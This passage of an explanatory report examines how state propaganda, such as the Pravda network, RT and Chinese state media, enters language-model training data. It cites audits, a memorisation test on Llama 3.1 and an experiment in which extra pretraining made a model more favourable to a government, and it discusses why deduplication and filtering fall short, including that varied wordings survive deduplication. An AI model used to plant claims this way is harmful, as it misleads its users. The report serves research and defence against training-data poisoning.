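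*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use to train models. By November 2025 the archive held about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages, up from 37 a year earlier. That is still very few compared with the roughly two billion pages in each monthly release, but they could make up a large share of the text about an obscure story.

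The researchers then gave Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model, the opening sentence of a known article and let it continue. When tested on a false story from the Russian state broadcaster RT about Ukrainian biological laboratories, it reproduced the text almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. But the model reproduced nothing from Reliable Russian News, a site with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Meta may have filtered those pages out, or each article may have appeared too few times for the model to memorise it.

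The test could not show whether models have memorised Pravda articles, because the model's training text ends in December 2023 and the network published most of the articles after that. The model might also recite the RT story and still call it false when asked.

The strongest evidence that propaganda in training data can affect a model's answers comes from *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues. They found that 3.1 million Chinese-language documents (1.64%) in CulturaX, an open training dataset, matched media scripted or curated by the Chinese state. They then further pretrained a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's nearly 80% of the time.

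This experiment changed the model's training, so it establishes the cause much more clearly than an audit can. However, it measured favourability, not whether the model accepted particular false claims. For commercial models, human annotators rated the Chinese answer as more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons, but this could have other causes, such as how companies fine-tune models in each language.

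### Deduplication and filtering

Developers usually remove duplicate documents before training, a step called deduplication. This can greatly weaken the effect of mass copying. Suppose 900 websites carry the same false article and 100 others carry different accurate ones. The false claim appears in 90% of the documents before deduplication and about 1% afterwards. If the 900 false articles are all worded differently, however, the share may stay at 90%.

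Deduplication is also often incomplete. FineWeb, an open dataset built from Common Crawl, removes duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. Li and colleagues found 118 million state media articles in FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart, and estimated that removing duplicates across the collection would leave 58 million. Translations are harder to detect than copies, and the Pravda network publishes in dozens of languages. The versions that remain after deduplication may also influence models the most, since varied documents helped models use an implanted claim more than paraphrases did.

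Filtering training data removes unwanted sources rather than repeated text. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network. They knew of no earlier model trained with such filtering of Russian propaganda. Meta told NPR that it also filters its training data but gave no details about the sources it removes.

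Blocking known websites has limits, because the Pravda network keeps adding new addresses and its stories also appear at the outlets it copies. The stories can also spread through respected sites such as Wikipedia. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages. A filter that blocks the Pravda sites would leave those pages in the training text, along with any false claims contributors took from the network.

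The supply of reliable text also matters. Many independent public broadcasters now block web crawlers, while state-controlled outlets mostly do not. In FineWeb's English crawls, state-controlled outlets' share of state and public media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. State and public media together still make up less than 1% of English pages, but they make up 17.8% of Uyghur pages, where a repeated claim would have far less competition. Adding fact-checking articles to the training data may greatly improve models' answers about false claims, according to research by Morgan Wack of the University of Zurich and others, described by NPR.
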